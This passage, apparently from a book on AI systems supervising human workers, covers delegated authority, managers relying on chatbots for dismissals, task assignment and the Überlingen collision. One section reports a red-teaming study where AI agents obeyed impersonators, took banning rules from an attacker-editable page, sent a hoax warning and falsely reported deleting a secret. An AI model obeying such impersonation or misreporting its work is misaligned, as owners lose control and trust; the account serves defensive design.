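Marketplaces such as RentAHuman partly avoid the problem because the worker sells a single errand and can refuse it before starting, which is close to Simon's sales contract. But most of the actors in a modern economy, counted by the head, are employees (Simon, 1991). An employee's arrangement is defined by the range of orders they will accept.

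### The right to decide and the power to decide

A manager with the right to veto every decision can still lose control of nearly all of them, because a veto is useful only if the manager knows which decisions to reject. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this gap between the right to decide and actual control.

In the model, a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects. Some would be disasters, so neither wants to choose blindly. The boss has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the boss learns this, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, if there is one. If neither learns it, no project is chosen. The subordinate's proposal therefore determines the project when the boss is uninformed and the subordinate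 is informed, which has probability (1 − E)e.

Here the warehouse manager is the boss and the AI supervisor is the subordinate. If the manager informs herself about one decision in ten (E = 0.1) and the AI supervisor has the information it needs in nine out of ten (e = 0.9), the AI supervisor's proposal settles 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9). The manager keeps the right to decide every case but settles only 10% herself, and in the remaining 9% nothing happens.

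Suppose the company now gives the AI supervisor the formal right to decide as well. Its share of decisions rises only from 81% to 90%, which is every case it is informed about, because the manager's veto was changing who decided in just 9% of cases (E times e). So two settings that differ greatly in formal authority can be nearly the same in practice if the manager rarely informs herself. With the veto in place, she would have to inform herself in about 45% of cases for the AI supervisor's share to fall below half.

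The uninformed boss accepts the proposal because Aghion and Tirole assume that the two sides' interests overlap. They call this congruence, which here means the chance that the subordinate's preferred option is also good for the boss. If congruence is high enough, accepting blindly is better than doing nothing. With an AI supervisor, congruence is the chance that the option that best meets its stated goal is also what the company wants, and the company usually has to guess this number. If the warehouse makes 200 decisions a day, the software settles 162 of them, and at 95% congruence about eight of those go wrong daily without anybody noticing at the time. The worker's interests don't enter this calculation, because congruence covers only the boss and the subordinate who makes the proposal.

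The model also explains why checking tends to decline. A manager who looks into a case gets the result she wants. If she doesn't look, she still gets it with probability a × e, where a is congruence and e is the probability that the AI supervisor is informed. Her gain from looking is therefore proportional to 1 − ae. With congruence at 0.95, this is about 0.53 when the AI supervisor is informed half the time and about 0.15 when it is informed nine times out of ten. Skipping the check is a sensible response to better software, but her veto then loses its force. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* lists other conditions that raise a subordinate's real authority, including overload, urgent decisions, lenient rules and a good reputation. A busy warehouse with a lorry waiting and software that has been right all month meets most of these conditions.

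In Aghion and Tirole's model, the main reason to give subordinates formal authority is that they stop bothering to find things out if they expect to be overruled. An AI supervisor doesn't react this way, so this argument for letting it make final decisions largely disappears, and the remaining reason is that it saves time.

The other, more dangerous misfit is that the model assumes a subordinate who knows nothing makes no proposal, whereas a language model will usually make one anyway. The manager hasn't looked into 90% of cases, and she accepts the software's answer in all of them. They include the 9% of all cases in which neither she nor the software has any relevant information, and this is where she is most likely to approve a disastrous proposal. A fixed rule that blocks any proposal missing a required reading or record would catch some of these cases.

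### Managers who pass on a chatbot's decisions

Real authority can move to software even in a company that has never installed an AI supervisor. For example, a manager who asks a chatbot whom to promote and announces its answer as her own has not made the decision, even though she still has the formal authority to make it.

*Your manager might be asking AI* (Gilman, 2025) reports a survey by the career website Resume Builder, which covered more than 1,300 managers according to CBS News. Around 60% relied on AI for decisions about the people they managed. Of that group, 78% used it in deciding raises, 77% for promotions, 66% for layoffs and 64% for terminations. Nearly four in ten of all the managers surveyed therefore used AI in deciding terminations. Only about 32% of those using AI to manage people had formal training in doing so ethically, and 24% had no training at all.

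We can't tell from these numbers how much real authority moved, because they don't include anything like E. A manager who studied the attendance record for a week and then asked a chatbot to test her reasoning could count as a user, and so could one who asked it whom to fire and then fired that person. The survey makes the second case plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

In IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire*, a lawyer at a legal technology start-up says her manager made structural decisions, including hiring and firing, based solely on his conversations with ChatGPT, which staff could read through shared accounts. She says the company's direction changed from week to week and that she had three different roles and titles in her time there. By contrast, an employee of a food charity says her boss dismissed whatever the AI hadn't suggested, and nothing got decided.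 The accounts are anonymous and one-sided, and AInauten's *Wenn Chefs ChatGPT zum Management-Orakel machen* traces them to a single outlet, Futurism. Still, they match the second misfit above fairly well. The chatbot had little information about the start-up's clients but produced a proposal every week, and the manager seems to have treated each one as informed.

The same blurring appears in an American labour case, in which an employer blamed a chatbot for words the employer had sent under its own name. Daniela Melendez joined Autofit, a Texas seller of car body parts, in September 2024 and told a colleague she earned $22 an hour. The colleague, who had worked there for nine years and had never earned as much, went to the managers' office, and Autofit dismissed Melendez in October. In a written explanation to the state's unemployment office, the company said she had shared pay details with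 colleagues. US law generally protects employees who do that. The administrative assistant who prepared the explanation later testified that ChatGPT had added the part about pay.

In *Autofit Inc*, the judge (Steckler, 2026) found that the assistant had not relied on ChatGPT for that wording and that, even if she had, she could have read the text and taken the sentence out. The remedy includes reinstatement and back pay, according to a law firm's summary, Parsons Behle's *"It Wasn't Me, It Was ChatGPT" Doesn't Fly*. The case shows that a judge may hold a company to a written reason for a dismissal even when the employee who sent it blames a chatbot for the wording, but it is not evidence that a chatbot chose whom to dismiss. The ruling, dated 10 August 2026, may not last, since the NLRB's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions* lists the labour board's own decision as pending.

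### Experiments on who should assign the work

Experiments have tested assignment, the least alarming of the seven powers. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human–Robot Teams*, Gombolay and colleagues (2015) put people in small teams with a robot and varied whether the person, the robot or both allocated the tasks. The robot did better than people at part or all of the allocation, and participants preferred to give up control to it. The main findings concern efficiency and preference, not whether people thought the robot's division of work was fair. Participants also had no wages or long-term position at stake.

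*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse. Half the workers received their lists of items to pick from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and the other half received them from a human distributor. Workers given lists by the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation and picked roughly 16 to 18% faster. The rule for handing out the lists was the same in both groups, so the gain came from who seemed to be choosing, perhaps because workers suspect a person of having favourites.

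That is encouraging for an AI supervisor that deals out similar tasks by a simple rule, but less so for one that chooses a particular person for a particular job. An algorithm stops looking impartial once a pattern appears that nobody can explain. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the bar assignments that a crew member questioned were also made by an algorithm.

Both experiments predate supervisors built on language models, which may weigh things that a simple rule ignores. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, measured the weight given to one of these, the worker's enjoyment. They asked 800 people and 21 language models to act as a manager and assign each of a series of projects to a human or an AI worker. The manager knew how accurate each worker would probably be and how much the human would enjoy the project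 compared with their other work. The researchers then estimated how many points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy.

In the first study, with 200 people, a human who was ten points less accurate than the AI needed about 35 points of enjoyment to make up for it, a rate of about 3.5. People gave more weight to sparing someone a task they would dislike than to giving them one they would like. The other 600 participants also learned how much was at stake in each project, and their rate rose from about 3 at low stakes to 4 at medium and 6 at high.

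Most of the language models gave some weight to enjoyment too, but the amount varied widely, even among models from the same developer. The stakes also affected their choices far more than they affected people's. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave more weight to enjoyment than people did. At high stakes, 11 had a rate above 20, so in practice they almost always chose the more accurate worker.

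This bears on Simon's problem, because the wage a worker will accept depends partly on how much weight the boss gives to the worker's comfort. Switching the AI supervisor to a newer model could change that weight even if the company's instructions stay the same. And if the software labels most warehouse work "high stakes", workers' preferences may have almost no effect on assignments. The company should therefore define the stakes itself and test each new model on the same set of assignments. The study can't show what happens to real workers, because the choices were hypothetical and the researchers measured neither output nor whether workers felt fairly treated.

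Asking a model to be fair may not help much. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard (2025)* describes a simulation in which a language model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns paid tasks to its residents. The researchers measured fairness by how evenly the earnings were spread. Softer appeals in the instructions improved fairness modestly, and by less than direct incentives did. This suggests that a fixed rotation for the freezer would work better in the warehouse than asking the AI supervisor to share out the cold work fairly.

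### Handing over authority in stages

A company can change its settings over time. Tomašev and colleagues propose what they call graduated authority, in which an agent with little record works under tight limits and compulsory oversight, then gains freedom as evidence of its reliability builds up. The agent can have standing permission for routine work that is easy to reverse. High-stakes work would require permission that covers one task and expires with it, with a person's approval where appropriate. An automatic cut-off would withdraw the agent's permissions if its record suddenly worsened or its behaviour looked suspicious.

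In the warehouse, the AI supervisor might spend its first two months only recommending rotas, while the manager notes each change she makes and why. If her changes become rare and minor, the company moves the rota to the veto setting. It would return to recommendations after, say, two rotas that broke someone's stated availability. The record has to cover hard weeks as well as easy ones, since Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can build a good reputation by taking only simple, low-risk tasks. Success with rotas is also weak evidence for granting a different power, such as evaluation, because the AI supervisor lacks a different kind of information there.

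Authority must also pass from the AI supervisor to the people it directs. Tomašev and colleagues want an agent that delegates further to pass on only the permissions the job requires. They also distinguish strict execution of a narrow task from open-ended delegation, in which the recipient may work out the steps. A picker told to clear a spill needs authority to close the aisle, and an AI supervisor that can't close aisles can't grant it. The company should find such gaps in advance. Otherwise, the worker will have a duty without the authority to carry it out, like the employee at Andon Market who wasn't authorized to take a customer's money.

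Some of the framework suits software better than people. Tomašev and colleagues propose making agents in an open market more reliable by requiring whoever takes on a task to put money into escrow, which they lose if the work fails. For an hourly worker, that would mean paying a deposit to do a shift. They also warn against making staff feel micromanaged by algorithms, and suggest sometimes delegating to a group or through a qualified human intermediary, so that the software doesn't replace the relations between colleagues. For long chains of delegation they propose liability firebreaks, points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything that follows or stop and get fresh authority from a person. An AI supervisor in a warehouse has no money to pay for damages, so it would have to stop and get that authority unless the company agreed to cover the liability. These are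 proposals, and they report no workplace trials.

Their account of human control is close to Aghion and Tirole's. People who accept an authority develop a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without thinking, and managers can come to treat an AI system's suggestions the same way. The manager may end up in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where she has no meaningful control over the outcome but takes the blame for it. Tomašev and colleagues would deliberately make approval slightly harder, for example by requiring a written reason, but only for uncertain or serious decisions, because a manager who has to justify every decision soon approves whatever she is given. They also suggest giving people some tasks that software could do, to keep their skills up. In the warehouse, the manager could draw up one rota in four herself, which would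 take a few hours a month and keep her able to recognise a bad one.

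## Giving assignments that workers can understand and verify

A worker told to "move the pallets to bay 4 by 10:00" may have three groups of pallets in front of her, and she can't tell whether a lorry leaves at 10:00 or the software just picked a round number. A human supervisor would point at the right pallets and answer her question, but an AI supervisor has to specify the pallets and explain the deadline in the message.

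### What an assignment has to contain

In the twelve-person warehouse, a better version of the same order might read:

> Amina, please move the six pallets labelled K17 from aisle 9 to bay 4. They are going on the 10:30 lorry to Leeds. You have finished when all six are inside the yellow lines and you have scanned each one. Use a pallet truck, take one pallet at a time and don't stack them. The pallets contain drain cleaner. Two forklifts were working in bay 4 at 8:50, and there is no newer report. Please finish by 10:00; the lorry can wait until 10:45 if you need longer. This assignment comes from the warehouse's AI supervisor, which is allowed to assign moving work under permission 12, signed by Joan Price. If anything is unclear or unsafe, call Joan on 204.

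| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Task | Amina moves the wrong pallets, or only some of them |
| Purpose | The lorry breaks down, and she carries on with a job that no longer matters |
| Finished state | She leaves the pallets by the door, and the loader thinks they are still on their way |
| Limits | She saves time by stacking drain cleaner |
| Known hazards | She meets a forklift coming round the corner |
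| Deadline | She rushes for no reason, or the lorry leaves without the load |
| Who issued it | She can't tell an order from a colleague's suggestion or a hoax |
| Under what authority | She can't tell whether the AI supervisor may give this order |
| Whom to ask | She guesses, or stands and waits |

The finished state is easy to leave out because it seems obvious to whoever gives the order. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that was told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had defined when a message was dealt with. The researchers eventually limited it to unread mail. A person wouldn't make that mistake, but she might well stop at a different point than the AI supervisor intended. It also helps if someone else can check the finished state. Another agent in the study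 reported that it had deleted a secret, but its owner could still see the email in the mailbox. A scan of each pallet in bay 4 is better evidence than a message that the job is done.

The assignment itself should describe hazards by their effect on the worker. On 1 July 2002, technicians were working on the systems at Zurich's air traffic control centre when two aircraft under its control collided. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, the written directives about the work did not explain which equipment the controllers would lose. The lost equipment included the on-screen warning of an approaching conflict, and the controller on duty didn't know it was off. The controllers hadn't read the directives, although their schedule allowed time for it, so better directives would not have helped that night.

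Information about hazards also needs to include when they were observed. The Zurich controller told one crew that the other aircraft was "now" at 36,000 feet when it had already started descending, because his radar picture had not yet refreshed. If Amina knows the forklift report is from 8:50, she knows to look again.

The improved order runs to more than a hundred words, which is too long to read forty times a day. The issuer, the authority and the contact rarely change, so the app can show them in a fixed strip at the edge of the screen. Rules that apply to every pallet can go into training. The message then needs only the task, the reason, the finished state, the deadline and whatever is unusual today. If the AI supervisor adds a general safety reminder to every order, workers will learn to skip that line, even when it warns about forklifts.

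### Steps or a goal

The AI supervisor could also send this job as a list of steps (take truck 2, drive to aisle 9, lift the first pallet) or as a goal (have the Leeds load ready in bay 4 by 10:00). Steps suit a new worker, and they let colleagues predict where she will be. But if truck 2 has a flat battery, she has to ask for a new list, and because she doesn't know the aim, she can't tell when the steps no longer lead to it. With a goal, she can take another truck, but she might break a rule nobody mentioned, for example by leaving pallets in front of the fire door.

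Research on work design tends to favour giving workers goals rather than steps, largely for the workers' sake. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) summarises the principles. A good task includes preparation, planning, execution and control, and the worker can recognise it as a whole piece of work that matters to others. She has some freedom to choose her tools and how she coordinates with colleagues, and she can see what everyone has already achieved. These job design principles don't come from a test comparing goals with steps, so they don't settle which leads to fewer accidents.

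Whether to assign a goal or a list of steps depends mostly on who knows more about how to do the job. An AI supervisor that sees scans and stock records usually knows less about a blocked aisle than the person standing in it, so a goal with clear limits is a sensible default. Steps are better when their order keeps people safe, such as cutting the power to a conveyor before clearing a jam, or when two people have to coordinate their movements. One assignment can combine the two, with a goal for the whole job and fixed steps for the dangerous part.

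Giving a worker a goal also makes them responsible for how they reach it. If the company lets Amina choose her route but gives her only enough time for the unsafe one, it has effectively chosen the route and left her with the blame. The AI supervisor should therefore allow enough time for the slowest method that the rules permit.

### Checking where an order comes from

A worker also needs to know that an order is real. Good writing is no longer evidence of this, since anyone with a language model can imitate the AI supervisor's style. The simplest protection is to send every assignment through one known channel, such as the warehouse's app. Workers then know that a text message from an unknown number isn't a real assignment, however convincing it looks.

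But a known channel shows only that the AI supervisor sent the order. Someone with no authority may have talked the supervisor into sending it, a weakness that Shapira and colleagues documented. In February 2026 they gave AI agents email accounts, access to a chat server and control of their own machines. Each agent had an owner with authority over it. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

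Many of the agents did what non-owners asked if the request didn't look harmful. One handed over a list of 124 emails to a researcher who claimed to be in a hurry. Another researcher changed their display name to Chris, the name of the agent's owner. In the original channel, the agent noticed that the account number hadn't changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of its earlier suspicion, and it deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access.

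In a slower attack, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for the chat server. The agent then consulted the rules through a link to a page that the researcher could still edit. He later added a list of banned members, and the agent removed real people from the server. A warehouse could have the same problem if its AI supervisor took instructions from a shared spreadsheet that any agency driver could edit.

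The case closest to a workplace came after the two weeks had ended. A researcher posing as Chris told the agent that a named man was threatening him and asked it to warn everyone. The agent emailed its whole contact list. Because the agent really had sent the warning, checking the sender's address would not have helped the recipients. Several of them wrote within minutes to ask about it, but they were writing to the researcher behind the hoax.

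These cases don't show how often such failures happen. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and they exposed the agents to several users against the software's own security advice. The agents also resisted some attacks, including more than a dozen attempts to gain authority with fake system commands. Still, Shapira and colleagues argue that part of the problem is inherent in language models, which receive an owner's orders and a stranger's message as the same kind of text and so can't reliably tell which one carries authority.

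This suggests doing the check outside the language model. The company could keep a digitally signed record of the kinds of orders the AI supervisor may give, at which site and until when. A digital signature is a code computed from the record with a secret key, and it no longer matches if someone alters the record. An ordinary program would compare every assignment with the record before the worker sees it. In this warehouse the AI supervisor may assign ordinary picking but only recommend heavy lifts, so the program would hold back a heavy lift until Joan approved it. The program should take the weight from the stock records, because the AI supervisor might describe a 60 kg crate as ordinary moving. Shapira and colleagues didn't test such a scheme, but they warn that an impersonator can fool an agent that trusts a displayed name without cryptographic or multi-factor checks.

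Checking the signed record won't reveal a wrong order that the AI supervisor has the authority to give. A thief posing as Joan might get the AI to send the Leeds pallets to the wrong lorry, which is an order it is allowed to give. Amina's best protections are the order's stated purpose and a person she can call. Knowing the purpose lets her see that the lorry in bay 4 isn't the one for Leeds. She has to call the person using contact details she already has, such as the number on the canteen wall.

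Two of the agents show why. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. The agents rejected the claim, correctly, but they checked it by asking the chat account whether it was genuine. An impostor would have said yes. A worker who rings a number printed in a suspicious message is making the same mistake. (An AI supervisor that deliberately hides the purpose of an order is a different problem, and a known channel does nothing to prevent it.)

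### Two orders over Überlingen

Two genuine orders can still contradict each other. Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision is close, issues an instruction to climb or descend, which pilots call a resolution advisory. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

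A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft and was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated on quiet nights for years. The BFU found that he noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. About 43 seconds before the collision, he began telling the Tupolev crew to descend, and the pilot in command ordered the descent while the controller was still speaking. As the message ended, the Tupolev's TCAS issued "climb" and the Boeing's issued "descend".

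The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, said, "It says climb." The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The pilot at the controls pulled back for a moment, perhaps hesitating, and the descent stopped getting steeper. The controller had heard no reply, so he repeated his order, and the pilot pushed the nose down again. The Boeing crew was also descending, as its TCAS had instructed. The crew reported this to Zurich 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller had turned back to the Airbus and didn't hear. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

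Either source of instructions alone would probably have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have done so if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would normally have moved apart. Instead, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. TCAS can reverse an advisory, but only under strict conditions, which the two aircraft never met.

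The BFU could not determine why the pilot in command followed the controller rather than the device. He may have trusted controllers more, or doubted that the device's advisory allowed him to disobey an order. He may also not have known that the other crew would be getting the opposite advisory. Knowing this would have given him a strong reason not to descend.

### Repeating an order back

Pilots repeat a controller's instruction so that the controller can compare it with what he meant. Nurses who take drug orders by phone read them back to the doctor for the same reason. This catches mishearing, such as fifty milligrams for fifteen, and helps the person who gave the order notice a slip of the tongue. Silence is also informative, as when the Zurich controller repeated his order because the Tupolev crew hadn't answered the first one.

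When the crew did answer, the pilot in command correctly read back the order to descend fast to 35,000 feet. But he didn't mention that TCAS was telling him to climb, so the controller had no reason to think anything was wrong. He saw the Tupolev start down and considered the problem solved. The controller had also told the crew to look for the other aircraft ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left. The copilot corrected this inside the cockpit, but nobody told Zurich. One accident can't show how often read-backs catch errors, but this one shows that a correct read-back can leave both people wrong about the situation, because it confirms only that they have the same words.

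For a workplace, this suggests that a read-back should include something the worker can see. "Six K17 pallets to bay 4, one forklift still working there" confirms the order and gives the AI supervisor a fact it may lack. A tap on "OK" shows only that Amina touched the screen. For routine moves, scanning the pallet and the bay label is enough. Full read-backs are best kept for orders that are dangerous, unusual or hard to undo, because a worker who had to give one forty times a day would soon recite it without thinking. An ordinary program should compare the numbers in the read-back with those in the order, because a language model may accept "bay 14" as a typing error for "bay 4".

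Workers also need confirmation that their reports have been received. The Boeing crew's report went unanswered, and the crew didn't have enough time left to notice this and try again. When a worker reports that she can't follow an order, the app should show whether anyone has received the report.

### Deciding in advance which order prevails

When the Überlingen collision happened, there was already a rule for conflicts between a controller's instruction and a TCAS advisory, but not every document a pilot might rely on included it. ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, pointed out after the collision that training guidance from 1997 had told pilots to follow the advisory. But ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's flight manual described keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most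 important ways to avoid a collision, while another passage prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

The danger was known before the collision. Law (2002) was already preparing a warning for *ACAS Bulletin* about poor responses to advisories, and his first example was a busy controller whose instruction contradicted an advisory.

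ICAO then removed the doubt with procedures approved for use from 2003, which require pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Warnings of a stall, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) or the ground take priority over TCAS. ICAO ranked advisories above controllers' instructions because the controller may not know that an advisory exists and because the advisories in the two aircraft complement each other. FlightGlobal reported a third reason, that a controller's radar is less accurate than TCAS and updates more slowly.

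A workplace with an AI supervisor needs to set a similar ranking before the first conflict. In the warehouse, alarms might come first, then anyone's call to stop for safety, then the manager on shift, then the AI supervisor. Everyone whose movements have to fit together should follow the same ranking. If one forklift driver obeys Joan and another obeys the AI supervisor, both may drive into the same blind corner while following genuine orders. The company should put the ranking in one place and remove any manual that contradicts it.

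When one order overrides another, whoever issued the overridden order also has to be told. If Joan tells Amina to leave the pallets, the app should cancel the pallet assignment at once, or the AI supervisor will send it again, as the Zurich controller repeated his instruction. BFU recommended that aircraft send advisories to controllers automatically for a similar reason, since a busy pilot may report them late or not at all.

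A named person has to be responsible for warning others when part of the system is down. Zurich's manual required the centre to tell its neighbours when it switched off the main telephone system, but didn't assign anyone to do it. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and couldn't get through. Staff also need to practise handling contradictory instructions. The Tupolev crew had learned about TCAS without a simulator, and the Boeing crew's simulator sessions had never included a controller who contradicted it.

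Pilots follow TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, over the air traffic controller because it does one narrow job with more current information and coordinates both aircraft. An AI supervisor in a warehouse does many jobs and often has less information than the worker on the spot, so warehouses should not copy this ranking of machine over human. By the same reasoning, a gas alarm should take priority over the AI supervisor, and so should a worker who can see that bay 4 is full.

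Unlike an aircraft in flight, most workers can also stop. A "stop and ask" rule will therefore settle many conflicts that would be fatal in the air. It won't work when someone has a load half lifted or a chemical process is under way, so those jobs need their own rule.

Finally, the pilots' own lives depended on obeying the right source, and none of them gained anything by obeying the wrong one. Amina may have a reason to obey the wrong one if the AI supervisor sets her shifts and Joan doesn't. The company has to make sure that following the ranking never reduces her hours or her score, even when it makes the lorry late.

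## Getting measurements, questions and refusals back from workers

Amina moves the six pallets, and the AI supervisor receives six scans, the last at 10:14 instead of 10:00. The scans don't show that she waited eleven minutes for a forklift to leave bay 4 or that she stopped to wipe up a leak, so the AI supervisor will have this information only if she reports it.

The system collects measurements whether or not the worker wants to send them. In a warehouse they include scans, camera images and the position of the handheld scanner, and in a shop or a taxi they also include customers' ratings. Measurements are easy to collect often, but they record what happened and rarely why. Workers can send reports, questions and refusals if they choose to and the app provides a way. A worker can explain a delay, though she may be mistaken about the cause or have a reason to make excuses. The AI supervisor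 should therefore store a measurement, such as a clock reading that shows she was fourteen minutes late, separately from her explanation that the bay was blocked, which somebody may have to check.

Software can do harm when it acts on its records as if they were complete. During the pandemic, Amazon offered warehouse workers flexible personal leave. According to an account on the website of SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, the leave system jammed and sent workers "a blizzard of job-abandonment notices", and staff scrambled to save those workers' jobs. The system had apparently registered the absences but not the reasons for them. A simple safeguard is to withhold any penalty when a worker's report contradicts the measurement until a person has reviewed both.

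### How measured output leads to an unsafe pace

Suppose the twelve pickers in Amina's warehouse average 100 items an hour, and the AI supervisor sets each month's target 5% above the previous month's average. If everyone hurries to meet each new target, it passes 130 within six months. The software records only that the pickers met their targets, because a strained back may take weeks to show and the injury goes into a different file.

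The average can also rise without anyone working faster. If two pickers each manage 80 items an hour and ten each manage 104, the average is 100. When the two slower pickers leave with sore shoulders, the average rises to 104, and the AI supervisor raises the target for the remaining workers because the higher pace now looks achievable.

The public record on pace and injuries at Amazon is unusually detailed, though the company disputes much of it. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) is a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), which Senator Bernie Sanders then chaired. It describes requirements for how many times an hour a worker completes a task, how long each task takes and how long she may go without completing one. According to the report, Amazon did not adjust the hourly rates for extreme heat.

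Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, according to the report. In each of the past seven years, its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in the rest of the industry. The first gap is smaller partly because the industry average includes Amazon's own warehouses.

Higher injury rates may also reflect differences in goods, equipment and how thoroughly injuries are recorded, so two internal Amazon studies offer more direct evidence on whether pace causes injuries. Quartz summarises the first, Project Soteria, as finding that a faster pace led to more injuries. The second, Project Elderwand, looked for the largest number of picking movements a worker could repeat without injuring her back. Quartz summarises it as finding that workers routinely exceeded the recommended amount to meet quotas. Senate staff report that Amazon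 declined to impose Elderwand's limit and continued to use very short breaks, which had shown no effect on such injuries.

Amazon called the report "wrong on the facts" and its information selective and outdated. A company spokesperson told ABC News that a second team had examined Soteria's methods and findings and judged them invalid. She also said that Soteria had come up in a Washington state case over four alleged safety violations, and that a judge had ruled for Amazon that July. Regulators were appealing the ruling at the time.

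The report's evidence from both workers and Amazon is limited. Nearly 500 workers told the committee their stories, but people with injuries are more likely to come forward. Amazon supplied 285 documents, and the committee did not subpoena more. An account on the website of Sen. Bernie Sanders's office attributes the lack of a subpoena to "political headwinds". Without the full internal studies, outsiders can't tell whether Soteria's analysis was sound. The injury figures and the existence of the Elderwand limit are better supported than the claim about how much of the difference is due to speed.

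A company can limit the pace before it has that answer. In Amina's warehouse, a person with ergonomic training could set a limit that the AI supervisor can't raise, with lower limits for hot days and awkward loads. Reports of pain and near misses should go into the same record as the scans, because the AI supervisor can already lower a target but can't do so sensibly if it only receives items per hour.

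### Feedback from an AI and from a manager

Measurements can also help workers, if the software uses them to explain how to do the job better. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, tested this at a large financial company in Asia whose call-centre staff collected overdue loans. The company randomly divided 265 new employees into four groups for a month. An AI system wrote the feedback for about half of the employees, and experienced managers wrote it for the rest. In each half, the company told about half the employees that the feedback came from the AI and the others that it came from a manager. Many employees were therefore told the wrong source, which let the researchers separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of its label.

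Each employee made 100 calls a day to a randomly assigned list of borrowers. The AI and the managers each reviewed five of those calls, and every employee received a daily email in the same format that highlighted mistakes and suggested better wording.

| Who wrote the feedback | Whom the company named as its source | Average collected per employee per day, in local currency |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 11,212 |
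| AI | Manager | 11,882 |
| Manager | AI | 9,994 |
| Manager | Manager | 10,489 |

Employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received a manager's. Employees who believed the feedback came from an AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. If a company tells its staff the truth about where their feedback comes from, the AI's advantage over managers falls to about 7% (first row versus last row).

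The AI's emails identified more than twice as many mistakes and suggested more corrections for each. Employees who thought an AI had written the feedback trusted it less, worried more about losing their jobs to software and corrected fewer mistakes. The lower trust and greater worry may explain why they corrected fewer, but Tong and colleagues treat this evidence as suggestive because the experiment randomised only the feedback and its label.

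They also found that the label did less harm among employees who had been there longer, and they suggest using AI feedback for veterans and human managers for novices. This suggestion goes well beyond their data, because everyone in the experiment was still on probation and nobody had worked there for more than seven months.

The AI could assess workers more easily here than it could in Amina's warehouse, because a recorded phone call captures most of what a debt collector does, while a scan shows very little of a picker's work. The feedback was also less threatening than a supervisor's usually is, because the managers in the experiment only trained staff, and the personnel department decided on promotions and dismissals.

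The label's negative effect seems to conflict with the Alibaba experiment by Bai and colleagues, in which workers picked faster when a machine appeared to assign their work. But those workers were receiving tasks, while the debt collectors were receiving criticism and may have wondered what else the company would do with a list of their mistakes. A warehouse that uses an AI supervisor both to assign tasks and to criticize work should expect staff to react differently to each. It could at least let them mark a criticism as wrong and explain why, though the experiment with debt collectors did not test this.

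### When overrides help and when they cost money

Workers also send information back by not following the software's instructions. Alibaba's packing algorithm specifies which items go in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which on the whole made packing slower.

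The researchers distinguish two reasons workers depart from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution, for example because a coat folds smaller than its listed size. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly. For example, the items may fit in the small box in only one arrangement, so a packer with a queue behind her uses a bigger box.

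Sun and colleagues built an algorithm that predicted which packages workers would switch to a larger box, and prescribed the larger box from the start for those it targeted. In a randomised trial on Alibaba's orders, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages, and their average packing time fell by 4.5%. The larger boxes may cost more in material, but WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) reports that shorter packing delays saved more than the extra material cost. Many of the original deviations therefore pointed to instructions that looked efficient but were too awkward to follow, and the company could fix those instructions only because it had recorded the deviations.

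Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts that let its merchants overrule a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. This is probably because the tool has little sales history for new parts, which makes the merchants' knowledge more useful, while it has years of data on old parts, so overriding it mostly adds error.

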